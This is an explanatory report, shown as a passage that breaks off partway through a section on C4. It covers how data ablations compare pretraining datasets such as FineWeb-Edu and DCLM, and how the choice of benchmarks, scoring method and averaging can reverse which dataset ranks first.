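# How the Choice of Benchmarks Changes Which Training Data Looks Best for a Language Model

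## How training data is compared: data ablations and the benchmarks they use

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers start with random internal settings and adjust them over billions or trillions of tokens of text, called the pretraining data, to improve the model's predictions.

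Much of that text comes from the web. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has collected web pages since 2007. Its April 2024 snapshot holds 2.7 billion pages. Raw pages contain menus, adverts and gibberish, and some duplicate others, so developers extract the readable text, filter it and remove duplicates. Each step has settings, so two teams that start from the same crawl can end up with quite different datasets. They then need to know which version produces the better model.

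Reading samples of text is not enough to tell which training data is better. FineWeb is an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, released in 2024. Hugging Face's report on the dataset, *FineWeb*, says that "high quality" is a poorly defined term and that people cannot always recognize it by reading a document. The team learned this when they removed duplicates. They had assumed that removing more was always better, so they checked every snapshot against all the newer ones. This removed about 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, yet models trained on the result scored hardly any better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. One cause appeared in a test on a 2013 snapshot, where the 10% of text that was kept produced a worse model than the 90% that was removed. The kept text contained far more adverts and keyword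 lists.

Measurements that take little compute can also mislead. One old method trains a model on text considered clean, typically Wikipedia, and rates other text by how well that model predicts it. These ratings do not always match how well models trained on the rated text perform. Training loss, a model's average prediction error as it learns, can mislead in a similar way. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages, because Wikipedia's next token is easier to predict, but is not necessarily more capable. Human ratings of the models' writing would probably be the most faithful test, but they are slow and expensive, and the models often need extra training first to make them conversational.

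A data ablation is an experiment that trains identical models on different versions of the training data, so that developers can trace differences in score to the data. The word "ablation" means cutting away. In the simplest case, researchers apply a processing step to one version of the data and not the other, but they also use the method to compare whole datasets.

### FineWeb's design, step by step

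In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested many filters, including one that drops pages consisting mostly of very short lines. They drew a random sample of the same size, about 28 billion tokens, from each version of the data and trained a model on each sample. The models all had 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the same architecture (Llama, with 24 layers), tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), training settings and number of training steps.

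The team then trained a second model for each version, with a new random sample of the text and a different random starting point, and averaged the two scores to reduce the effect of a lucky sample or start. It tested every model on the same eight benchmarks, its benchmark suite, and compared the averages over the suite. An average like this is an aggregate score, a single number that combines a model's results on several benchmarks.

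This procedure has to detect small differences. Sixteen candidate filter settings all ended with aggregate scores between 42.0% and 42.9%. Together, the three filters that the team kept raised the score by about one point.

The "Chinchilla" rule, a standard guideline for balancing a model's size against the length of its training, recommends roughly 28 billion tokens for a model this small. Testing the effects of duplicates requires more text, so the team used up to 350 billion tokens. It explained why with an extreme case of 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A random sample of 28 billion tokens from these snapshots would contain each page 0.14 times on average, so the model would rarely see the same page twice and the experiment would reveal little about the harm of repetition. At 350 billion tokens, the average is 1.75 copies. The team also used the longer runs to confirm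 that the gains from successive filters added up.

Every dataset contributes the same number of tokens, so the design compares text token for token and doesn't account for the datasets' sizes. FineWeb holds 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of pages that a classifier rated as educational, holds 1.3 trillion. Each supplies 350 billion to the comparison. A developer who plans to train on ten trillion tokens would repeat FineWeb-Edu several times, and so must also consider size.

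These comparisons take a lot of computing even with small models. The FineWeb team trained over 70 of them, using an estimated 80,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s. When Hugging Face later built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Nearly no one could repeat such comparisons at the size of a leading model, so developers rely on proxy models, which are small models trained to predict which data will suit a large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive open study of this practice, follows the same basic plan on a larger scale, with 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

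### The benchmarks

FineWeb's eight benchmarks all consist of questions with a fixed set of answers. The table has nine rows because ARC comes in two parts, Easy and Challenge. The items in the table are invented, with the right answer listed first. The sizes come from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a published standard for testing language models. Each size is for the test set if its answers are public, and otherwise for the validation set, a second held-out portion.

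| Benchmark | Task | An item in its style | Answers | Chance | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science exams | Which tool measures mass? Balance / ruler / clock / thermometer | 4 | 25% | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science exams, harder for simple programs | Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one in the same room? It carries heat away from the hand / It gives off cold air / It has no heat / It is wet | 4 | 25% | 1,172 |
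| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Which amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery? Thirteenth / Eleventh / Fifteenth / Nineteenth | 4 | 25% | 14,042 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation | A man cracks two eggs into a bowl and picks up a whisk. He… beats the eggs / sweeps the floor with the bowl / whisks the shells into his coat / pours the whisk into a glass | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
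| PIQA | Physical common sense | To dry wet boots overnight: stuff them with newspaper / stuff them with cling film | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a gap with one of two nouns | The ladder did not fit in the van because the ___ was too long. Ladder / van | 2 | 50% | 1,267 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | Where would you look for a clean plate? Cupboard / garage / bath / letterbox / wardrobe | 5 | 20% | 1,221 |
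| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts, applied | A plant that spends a month in a dark cupboard will… run short of food / bear more fruit / turn greener / grow thicker leaves | 4 | 25% | 500 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | Sam spilled coffee on a colleague's notes. What will Sam do next? Apologise / go swimming / ask for a pay rise | 3 | 33% | 1,954 |

The FineWeb team limited each large benchmark to 1,000 questions so that it could test models repeatedly during training. Its evaluation file lists each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate task, and the limit seems to apply per task, so most of MMLU's questions are still used.

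The ARC benchmark is split into an Easy set and a Challenge set. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (*Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, 2018) collected 7,787 exam questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13 and ran two simple programs on them. One program searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and an answer. The other measured how often words from the question and words from an answer occur close together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set. The question of which instrument measures air pressure is in the Easy set, because many web pages mention barometers. The two sets cover nearly the same mix of school grades, so "Challenge" means hard for these two programs, and not necessarily hard for a child.

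MMLU tests book knowledge the most. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect its questions from free online sources such as practice papers for medical licensing and graduate entrance exams. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, and the paper's estimate for experts is about 90%.

HellaSwag and PIQA are easy for people but were designed to be hard for models. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built *HellaSwag* from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, using the real ending of each passage as the correct answer. They had a language model write the wrong endings, kept those that a second model could not tell from real text, and asked people to remove any that were plausible. People scored above 95% on the resulting questions. For *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked crowd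 workers for a practical goal, a way to reach it, and a variant that would subtly fail. In roughly 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

*GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) describes WinoGrande as using pairs of almost identical sentences in which changing one trigger word changes the right answer. For example, if the ladder sentence ended in "too short", the answer would be the van.

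The suite tests school knowledge as well as everyday narrative and household common sense, and data that helps with school knowledge may not help with the rest. FineWeb-Edu, for example, made its large gains on the school-knowledge benchmarks MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA.

Frontier models have largely solved these tests. In 2024, Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, already scored 97.7% on ARC-Easy and 93.7% on ARC-Challenge, and the leading models of 2026 are far stronger. Developers still use the tests because they choose training data by testing it on small models. In the same study, OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, scored 38.6% on ARC-Challenge, 33.4% on MMLU and 65.2% on HellaSwag. These scores are above chance but low enough for better data to raise them noticeably. A model of this size would score near chance on a test hard enough for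 a frontier model. In 2025, Hugging Face still used FineWeb's list of benchmarks for its small-model experiments, except for SocialIQA, which it had found too noisy.

### How a base model chooses an answer

A base model has only been pretrained. It has not learned to follow instructions, so testers do not rely on it to write out an answer. They measure the probability the model gives each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most likely one as its choice.

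Take the spoon question from the table. The tester gives the model the question, the word "Answer:" and then one of the four answers, and records the probability of each token in that answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these numbers. Products of small numbers are awkward, so testers add up logarithms instead. For "It carries heat away from the hand", a model might give the seven words log-probabilities of −1.9, −4.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.5, −0.8 and −3.5, which sum to −13.6. A log-probability closer to zero means a likelier answer. Invented but realistic figures for all four answers would be:

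| Answer | Characters | Log-probability | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries heat away from the hand | 34 | −13.6 | −0.40 |
| It gives off cold air | 21 | −10.5 | −0.50 |
| It has no heat | 14 | −8.4 | −0.60 |
| It is wet | 9 | −7.2 | −0.80 |

On the raw log-probabilities the model's choice is "It is wet", which comes out about 600 times as probable as the correct answer. The reason is mostly length. Each further token multiplies in another number below one, so a long answer pays for every word. Length-normalised scoring corrects for this by dividing an answer's log-probability by its length before choosing the likeliest answer:

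score(*a*) = ln P(*a* | *q*) / number of characters in *a*

Here *q* is the question and *a* is the answer. Now the correct answer has the best score, −0.40, so the model gets the question right. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.

Some testers divide by the number of tokens instead of characters. Gu and colleagues count the space before the answer as part of its length, while the FineWeb file uses a variant that leaves it out. For ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, Gu and colleagues prefer another correction, ln P(*a* | *q*) − ln P(*a* | "Answer:"), which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. This helps when the right answer is worded unusually, such as "whirlpool bath" where a model would be more likely to produce "bathtub".

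WinoGrande needs no correction because the scored text is the same for both answers. The tester inserts each noun into the gap and compares the probabilities of the words after the gap. For the ladder sentence, the tester compares the probability of "was too long" after "because the ladder" with its probability after "because the van".

Scoring the full text of each answer in this way, without showing the model the alternatives, is the cloze format. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model scores only the letters. Answer length then no longer affects the score, since each letter is normally a single token, but the model has to connect each letter with its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in the multiple-choice format. FineWeb's team switched it to cloze because, according to a comment in its published evaluation file, Hugging Face's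 *lighteval tasks*, the multiple-choice version produces generally random results on small models. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), the organisers' report on a competition on testing models early in training, describes the same pattern. The organisers' smaller models stayed near 25% on multiple-choice MMLU, while scores on a cloze version of the same questions rose clearly during training.

The FineWeb tests were also zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples, whereas Gu and colleagues put five solved examples before every question.

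### Two meanings of "normalised accuracy"

The phrase "normalised accuracy" has two unrelated uses in this field, and both appear in comparisons of training data. The first is accuracy after length normalisation. *your first task*, a guide to the widely used testing program LM Evaluation Harness, lists this measure for multiple-choice tasks as "acc_norm", alongside plain accuracy, "acc". Length normalisation works within each question, so it can change which answer counts as the model's choice, as in the spoon example, and therefore how many questions the model gets right.

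The second use concerns guessing. A score of 50% is worthless on PIQA and respectable on HellaSwag. Chance-corrected accuracy puts benchmarks with different numbers of answers on a common scale, on which random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance turns a score of 65% on PIQA into (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30, and the same score on HellaSwag into (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.53. Because this correction rescales only the total score, it cannot change which of two models is ahead on any one benchmark. It can change the order in an average over several benchmarks, because it stretches some scores more than others. A tester may apply both corrections to a single result, picking each answer by log-probability per character and then rescaling the share of correct answers for chance.

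## A worked example: two datasets, six benchmarks and a tied average

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the web text for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The full training run would cover 11 trillion tokens and cost about $250,000 in computing, which was too much to repeat with different data. The team instead compared two candidates, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, in smaller data ablations. DCLM contained 3.8 trillion tokens of web text that a classifier had selected for resembling instructions and plain-language explanations.

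The team followed FineWeb's ablation design and trained each 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens. It also trained models on mixes of the two datasets. In the table, "60/40" means 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, and "40/60" means 40% FineWeb-Edu and 60% DCLM.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | 60/40 mix | 40/60 mix | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
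| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 41.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| *Plain mean* | 51.57 | 52.00 | 50.95 | 51.52 |
| *Chance-corrected mean* | 33.66 | 34.23 | 32.73 | 33.62 |

The scores on the six benchmarks are published percentages. The paper's table has no averages, so both means were calculated for this report from those scores. The chance-corrected mean adjusts each score for guessing before averaging.

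FineWeb-Edu beats DCLM on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA and loses to it on HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and PIQA. This is a task-level reversal, in which one dataset beats another on one benchmark and loses to it on a second. Some of these gaps are large for this kind of work. FineWeb-Edu leads by 4.0 points on ARC and DCLM leads by 3.9 on CommonsenseQA, whereas the three filters kept in FineWeb raised its aggregate score by about one point in total.

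These differences nearly cancel in the average. FineWeb-Edu's three leads add up to 2.0 + 4.0 + 1.1 = 7.1 points, and DCLM's add up to 2.2 + 3.9 + 0.7 = 6.8. The difference is 0.3 points, or 0.05 points per benchmark. After correcting for chance, the gap is 0.04.

FineWeb-Edu is therefore narrowly first. The paper rounds its scores to one decimal place, so each may be off by up to 0.05. If all twelve rounding errors favored FineWeb-Edu, they would add up to 0.6, which is twice the gap between the totals. That is very unlikely, and FineWeb-Edu is probably ahead on the exact scores too. But OpenBookQA's test set has only 500 questions, so each is worth 0.2 points, and two more wrong answers by the FineWeb-Edu model would have put DCLM first.

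### Leaving out one benchmark

We can see how much a ranking depends on the suite by dropping each benchmark in turn and averaging the other five.

| Benchmark left out | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | First | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.57 | 51.52 | FineWeb-Edu | 0.05 |
| MMLU | 54.38 | 54.72 | DCLM | 0.34 |
| ARC | 50.38 | 51.12 | DCLM | 0.74 |
| OpenBookQA | 53.50 | 53.66 | DCLM | 0.16 |
| HellaSwag | 49.86 | 49.36 | FineWeb-Edu | 0.50 |
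| CommonsenseQA | 54.64 | 53.80 | FineWeb-Edu | 0.84 |
| PIQA | 46.64 | 46.44 | FineWeb-Edu | 0.20 |

Dropping any benchmark that FineWeb-Edu wins puts DCLM first, because FineWeb-Edu's total is only 0.3 points higher and its smallest lead on any benchmark it wins is 1.1 points. Dropping any benchmark that DCLM wins keeps FineWeb-Edu first and widens its lead. The winner of each of the seven rows stays the same when the means are corrected for chance.

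So a team that left out OpenBookQA, perhaps because 500 questions seemed too few, would have found DCLM slightly better. A team that left out PIQA, perhaps because many of its items depend on a word or two, would have found DCLM slightly worse. Both omissions would be easy to defend, and neither team would have had reason to suspect that its choice of benchmarks had decided the result.

### Every suite that the six benchmarks allow

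The same check can be run on every possible suite. Six benchmarks can form 2⁶ − 1 = 63 suites, leaving out the empty one. The counts below were calculated for this report from the published scores and are not results from the paper. They use plain means, and no suite ends in a tie.

| Benchmarks in the suite | Possible suites | FineWeb-Edu first | DCLM first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
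| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 33 | 30 |

Using larger suites does not settle which dataset is better. Among the 22 suites with at least four benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu scores higher on 12 and DCLM on 10. Some smaller suites show a clear difference. FineWeb-Edu leads by 2.4 points (45.6 to 43.3) on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, while DCLM leads by 2.3 (59.8 to 57.5) on HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and PIQA.

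Chance-corrected means also give 33 wins to 30, but the winner changes on two suites. On the suite of MMLU, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, the plain mean favours FineWeb-Edu and the corrected mean favours DCLM. On the suite of MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, the plain mean favours DCLM and the corrected mean favours FineWeb-Edu.

The count's weakness is that it gives all 63 suites equal weight, though people don't choose benchmarks at random. A suite of PIQA alone would convince no one, and a developer who wants a model for schoolwork has good reason to prefer the suites on which FineWeb-Edu does better. The count still rules out the possibility that one dataset is better on all but a few unusual suites.

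### Two choices behind the six rows

Ben Allal and colleagues list WinoGrande among the benchmarks for these ablations, but their table has no row for it. If it were added to the average as a seventh benchmark, DCLM would need to win it by only slightly more than 0.3 points to take first place.

The other choice is to combine ARC's Easy and Challenge sets in one row. The figure in the ablation table is presumably their mean, since *SmolLM2 1.7B*, Hugging Face's model card for the finished model, labels its ARC score "ARC (Average)". Many suites list the two sets separately, which here would count ARC's 4.0-point gap twice and raise FineWeb-Edu's lead from 0.05 to 0.61 points (52.41 against 51.80).

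### The same two datasets in another study

In *Open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens each of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The DCLM model scored 66% on WinoGrande, compared with 64% for the FineWeb-Edu model. A gap of that size in the SmolLM2 ablations would have put DCLM first on average by about a quarter of a point.

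Their suite has eleven tests, counting ARC's two sets separately. Four of them are missing from the SmolLM2 table: WinoGrande, COPA (cause and effect), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and LAMBADA (predicting a word from a long passage). DCLM has the higher average, 64% to 60%. The leads on the benchmarks that both studies use are as follows, in points.

| Benchmark | SmolLM2 ablations, 350 billion tokens | Open-sci-ref, 1 trillion tokens |
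|---|---|---|
| MMLU | FineWeb-Edu by 2.0 | DCLM by 8 |
| ARC (mean of both sets) | FineWeb-Edu by 4.0 | FineWeb-Edu by 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | FineWeb-Edu by 1.1 | FineWeb-Edu by 3 |
| HellaSwag | DCLM by 2.2 | DCLM by 4 |
| CommonsenseQA | DCLM by 3.9 | DCLM by 24 |
| PIQA | DCLM by 0.7 | FineWeb-Edu by 1 |

Averaged over these six rows, DCLM leads by about five points in the second study but ties with FineWeb-Edu in the first. MMLU and CommonsenseQA account for all of that lead. On the other four benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu is ahead by roughly half a point in both studies. The FineWeb-Edu model in the second study scored only 23% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, and a different question format probably explains much of the gap. Nezhurina and colleagues use length-normalised scoring for ARC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA, but not for MMLU or CommonsenseQA.

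Nezhurina and colleagues also published their own leave-one-out check, on nine datasets at 300 billion tokens each. DCLM stayed ahead of FineWeb-Edu whichever test they dropped, coming second each time while FineWeb-Edu came third or fourth. The rank of MixtureVitae, a dataset built mainly from permissively licensed text, changed more. It came fourth on the full average, seventh without CommonsenseQA, and third when either COPA or HellaSwag was dropped. The researchers conclude that the order of the middle group depends on which tests are in the suite.

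As these two studies show, however, a leave-one-out check can reveal that a ranking depends on one benchmark, but not that it depends on something all the averages share, such as how a team poses questions to the model.

### Choosing a mix

Ben Allal and colleagues mixed the two datasets instead of picking one. After trying several ratios, they chose 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, because that ratio nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, matched DCLM on HellaSwag and came close to DCLM on CommonsenseQA. They describe the mix as a balance between educational content and more varied text in the style of real questions and answers.

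The 60/40 mix has the highest mean of the four models, 52.0, although its best result on any single benchmark is a tie for first with FineWeb-Edu on OpenBookQA. Its mean is highest because it never falls far behind the better of the two unmixed datasets. Its largest gap is 1.6 points, on CommonsenseQA, while FineWeb-Edu's is 3.9 on the same benchmark and DCLM's is 4.0 on ARC.

This also makes the 60/40 mix's first place much less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. It keeps the highest mean whichever single benchmark is dropped. Among all four models, it wins 35 of the 63 suites outright, DCLM wins 14, FineWeb-Edu 12 and the 40/60 mix one. FineWeb-Edu and the 60/40 mix tie on the remaining suite, which contains only OpenBookQA. A developer who does not know which benchmarks matter most has a better reason to choose the 60/40 mix than either dataset alone.

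The 40/60 mix scores below both of the datasets it combines on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, although one would expect a blend to score somewhere between them. On OpenBookQA the two mixes differ by 2.9 points, while the unmixed datasets differ by only 1.1. Some unknown interaction between the datasets could produce this, but chance seems more likely, and the table has no error bars to help decide. The 60/40 mix's lead in the mean, 0.43 points over FineWeb-Edu and 0.48 over DCLM, may also be partly due to chance.

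The team also had a practical reason for mixing that the benchmark scores do not reflect. It wanted to avoid repeating most datasets more than four or five times. The first 8 trillion tokens of the main run included about 6.9 trillion tokens of web text, so a model trained on FineWeb-Edu as its only web source would have gone through it more than five times. With the 60/40 ratio, the model saw FineWeb-Edu about three times and less than one full pass of DCLM. After those 8 trillion tokens, the team changed the ratio to 40/60.

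For SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter successor, Hugging Face tested the proportions again, training each model on 100 billion tokens with FineWeb-Edu's share set at 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80%. A share of 50% or 60% gave the best balance across benchmarks, and the team started the main run with equal parts of the two datasets.

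## Why a dataset gains on some benchmarks and loses on others

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both consist of pages from Common Crawl and differ mainly in the filter used to select them. Besides removing low-quality pages, a filter changes how much of the text is about chemistry or football, and how much of it takes the form of a textbook chapter, a forum thread or a set of instructions. A data ablation fixes the number of tokens, so more of one kind of page means less of another. A filter that selects more science pages and fewer pages about everyday life therefore tends to raise a model's scores on science exams and lower its scores on questions about everyday life.

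### FineWeb-Edu: from ratings to a threshold

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 random pages from one 2024 snapshot and had Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of each from 0 to 5. The prompt awarded points one at a time, the first for containing some information on an educational topic, even if adverts surrounded it. To reach three points, a page also had to be coherent and introduce ideas from a school curriculum. The prompt set primary and middle school as the standard to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

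The team then trained a classifier that takes much less compute to run to imitate these ratings. A small existing model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula predicted the rating from those numbers. The team fitted the formula on 410,000 of the rated pages and checked it on the other 50,000. With a cut-off of 3, its F1 score was 82%. F1 combines two shares: how many of the pages the classifier accepted had a rating of at least 3 from Llama 3, and how many of the pages with such a rating the classifier accepted. The score therefore measures agreement with Llama 3, not with teachers.

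Hugging Face chose the cut-off using benchmark scores. It trained small models on pages above various thresholds and found that a threshold higher than 3 further improved scores on the knowledge benchmarks but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA. It settled on 3 as the best compromise, which removed 92% of FineWeb. If it had tested only on MMLU and ARC, the same experiment would have favoured a stricter filter and a smaller dataset.

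In the longer runs of 350 billion tokens, MMLU rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu, and ARC rose from 46% to 57%, while HellaSwag fell slightly. ARC probably gained most because its questions come from school science exams and the prompt asked for school-level material.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA later tested the threshold on larger models in *Nemotron-CC*. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens each, 73% of which came from the dataset under test. One model used FineWeb-Edu, and another used a looser version that Hugging Face had also released, which has a threshold of 2 and contains 5.4 trillion tokens.

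| Benchmark | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Change with the stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 25.5 | 30.0 | +4.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.7 | 48.0 | +3.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.9 | 73.6 | +1.7 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 36.8 | 38.0 | +1.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.4 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.9 | +0.5 |
| SocialIQA | 45.2 | 43.5 | −1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 67.0 | 64.6 | −2.4 |
| PIQA | 79.5 | 76.4 | −3.1 |
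| HellaSwag | 75.4 | 70.7 | −4.7 |
| *Mean* | 53.2 | 53.2 | 0.0 |

The ten scores add up to 532.2 for the looser filter and 532.1 for the stricter one, a gap as small as the one between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM in the SmolLM2 ablations. Part of the difference on individual benchmarks may come from repetition rather than subject matter. Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu holds only about 0.2 trillion tokens after near-duplicates are removed, against 1.1 trillion for the looser version, so training on 730 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu repeats much of the text several times.

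### What the filter changed in the text

Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu by subject to see which topics the filter favoured. FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics. It had a smaller share on business, finance and law, on film and entertainment, and on travel and property.

They also used perplexity to measure how well models trained on each dataset predicted text from other sources. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Some of their results follow.

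| Text to predict | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Research papers from a broader collection | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Program code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia, sport and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| General web pages from Common Crawl | 14.5 | 18.3 |
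| Reddit discussions | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic text better and broad web and forum text worse. Within Wikipedia, it did better on mathematics and worse on entertainment. Wikipedia articles are all written in much the same style, so the subject must account for a good part of the gap. The team deliberately kept training pages that overlapped with the test texts because it wanted to know how well each dataset covers a domain. Some of the differences may therefore come from pages a model had already seen in training.

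The model that was better at predicting the general web was worse at MMLU and ARC. Common Crawl holds far more shopping, travel and celebrity pages than school lessons, so a model that predicts all of them well has used much of its limited training on topics that don't appear in exam questions.

### The DCLM filter

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, defined good text differently when they built DCLM's filter. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, used as examples of text to reject. The other half, the reference data, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations in simple words. The team then scored web documents with the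 classifier and kept the top 10%.

The choice of reference data had a large effect. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on data selected with different references and compared their mean chance-corrected accuracy over 22 benchmarks. The mean was 41.0 with instruction and forum data as the reference, 37.5 with a mix of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. On MMLU, however, accuracy was higher with Wikipedia alone (27.0%) than with the mix (24.4%). This is another task-level reversal, but a weak one, because 24.4% is no better than guessing and 27.0% is only slightly better.

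DCLM's classifier favors pages worded like an answer to someone's question, whether the topic is a video game or photosynthesis. It doesn't rate their educational value, which may be why DCLM does better than FineWeb-Edu on several benchmarks of everyday knowledge.

### Testing the explanation

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM also differ in how their makers extracted and cleaned the pages, so comparing the finished datasets doesn't show the effect of the filters alone. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) instead applied each filter separately to the same 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 29 billion tokens from each filtered version.

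They had also sorted the text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections, so they could ask which mix of pages suits a given benchmark. For topics and formats separately, they trained 512 tiny models, each on a different mix, and fitted a statistical model to estimate from the mix how well a language model would predict correct answers. They then searched for the best mix for MMLU and the best for HellaSwag.

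The best mix for MMLU had far more science and technology than the web does, followed by history and health. It also had more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The best mix for HellaSwag had more pages on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. HellaSwag's questions come partly from the how-to site WikiHow, so one would expect tutorials to help.

The table shows the benchmark scores of the full-size models. For the "rebalanced" column, the team first set the share of each topic and format, using a mix tuned to MMLU and HellaSwag together, then used the FineWeb-Edu filter to choose the best pages within each group.

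| Benchmark | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu filter | FineWeb-Edu filter, rebalanced | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 33.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.2 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 39.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| PIQA | 71.3 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 70.5 |
| WinoGrande | 56.1 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
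| CommonsenseQA | 59.0 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| SocialIQA | 49.9 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| *Mean* | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 55.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter helped on all four school-knowledge benchmarks, but on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA the model did worse than with no quality filter. Rebalancing the mix recovered the losses on HellaSwag and PIQA and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.1 points. The gain on HellaSwag is unsurprising, since the team had tuned the mix to that benchmark. PIQA was not a target, so its rise of 3.4 points is better evidence that the filter had left the model with too little practical, household text.

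In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from topic and format alone. They calculated the share of each topic and format among the pages a filter keeps, then drew random pages in those shares without using the filter. With FineWeb-Edu's shares, the random pages gave a mean score of 53.8, achieving 84% of the filter's gain over unfiltered text. With DCLM's shares, they gave 52.8, only 35% of that filter's gain.

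The shift in topics and formats explains most of the advantage of FineWeb-Edu's filter and about a third of DCLM's. The rest of DCLM's advantage must come from which pages it picks within each topic and format, perhaps because they are better written or contain fewer errors. But the 24 topics are broad, and a finer division might explain more.

### C4 and the punctuation filter

A dataset can also gain on one benchmark because of the form of its sentences. C4 is an open dataset of about 175 billion tokens, made from a single 2019 web snapshot using simple rules. While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues matched the performance of RefinedWeb, a newer and larger web dataset, but found that models trained on C4 still scored higher on some benchmarks, especially HellaSwag.

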